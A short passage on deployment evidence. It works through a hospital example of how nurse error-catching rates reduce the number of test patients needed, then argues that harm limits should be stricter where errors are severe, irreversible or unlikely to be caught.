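| A nurse who catches 80% of errors | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |

A nurse who catches 80% of errors reduces the number of test patients needed by 48,000, and one who catches 40% reduces it by 24,000. The hospital therefore has to measure what share of errors its nurses catch before it can rely on this reduction. If an error only delayed a patient by ten minutes, the hospital could accept many more than one a year and would need far fewer test patients. These numbers apply only to patients from the same source as the test patients. For a new disease, the hospital also needs tests with unfamiliar cases, a fallback and a way to withdraw the program quickly.

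Before deploying a system, developers should show that it keeps harm within a stated limit under the changes it is likely to meet, including changes that take it outside its intended conditions. This standard is more defensible than requiring the system to handle every unforeseen case, which is too strong a requirement. The limit should be stricter, and the evidence stronger, the more harm an error could do, the harder it would be to reverse and the less likely a supervisor would be to catch it.
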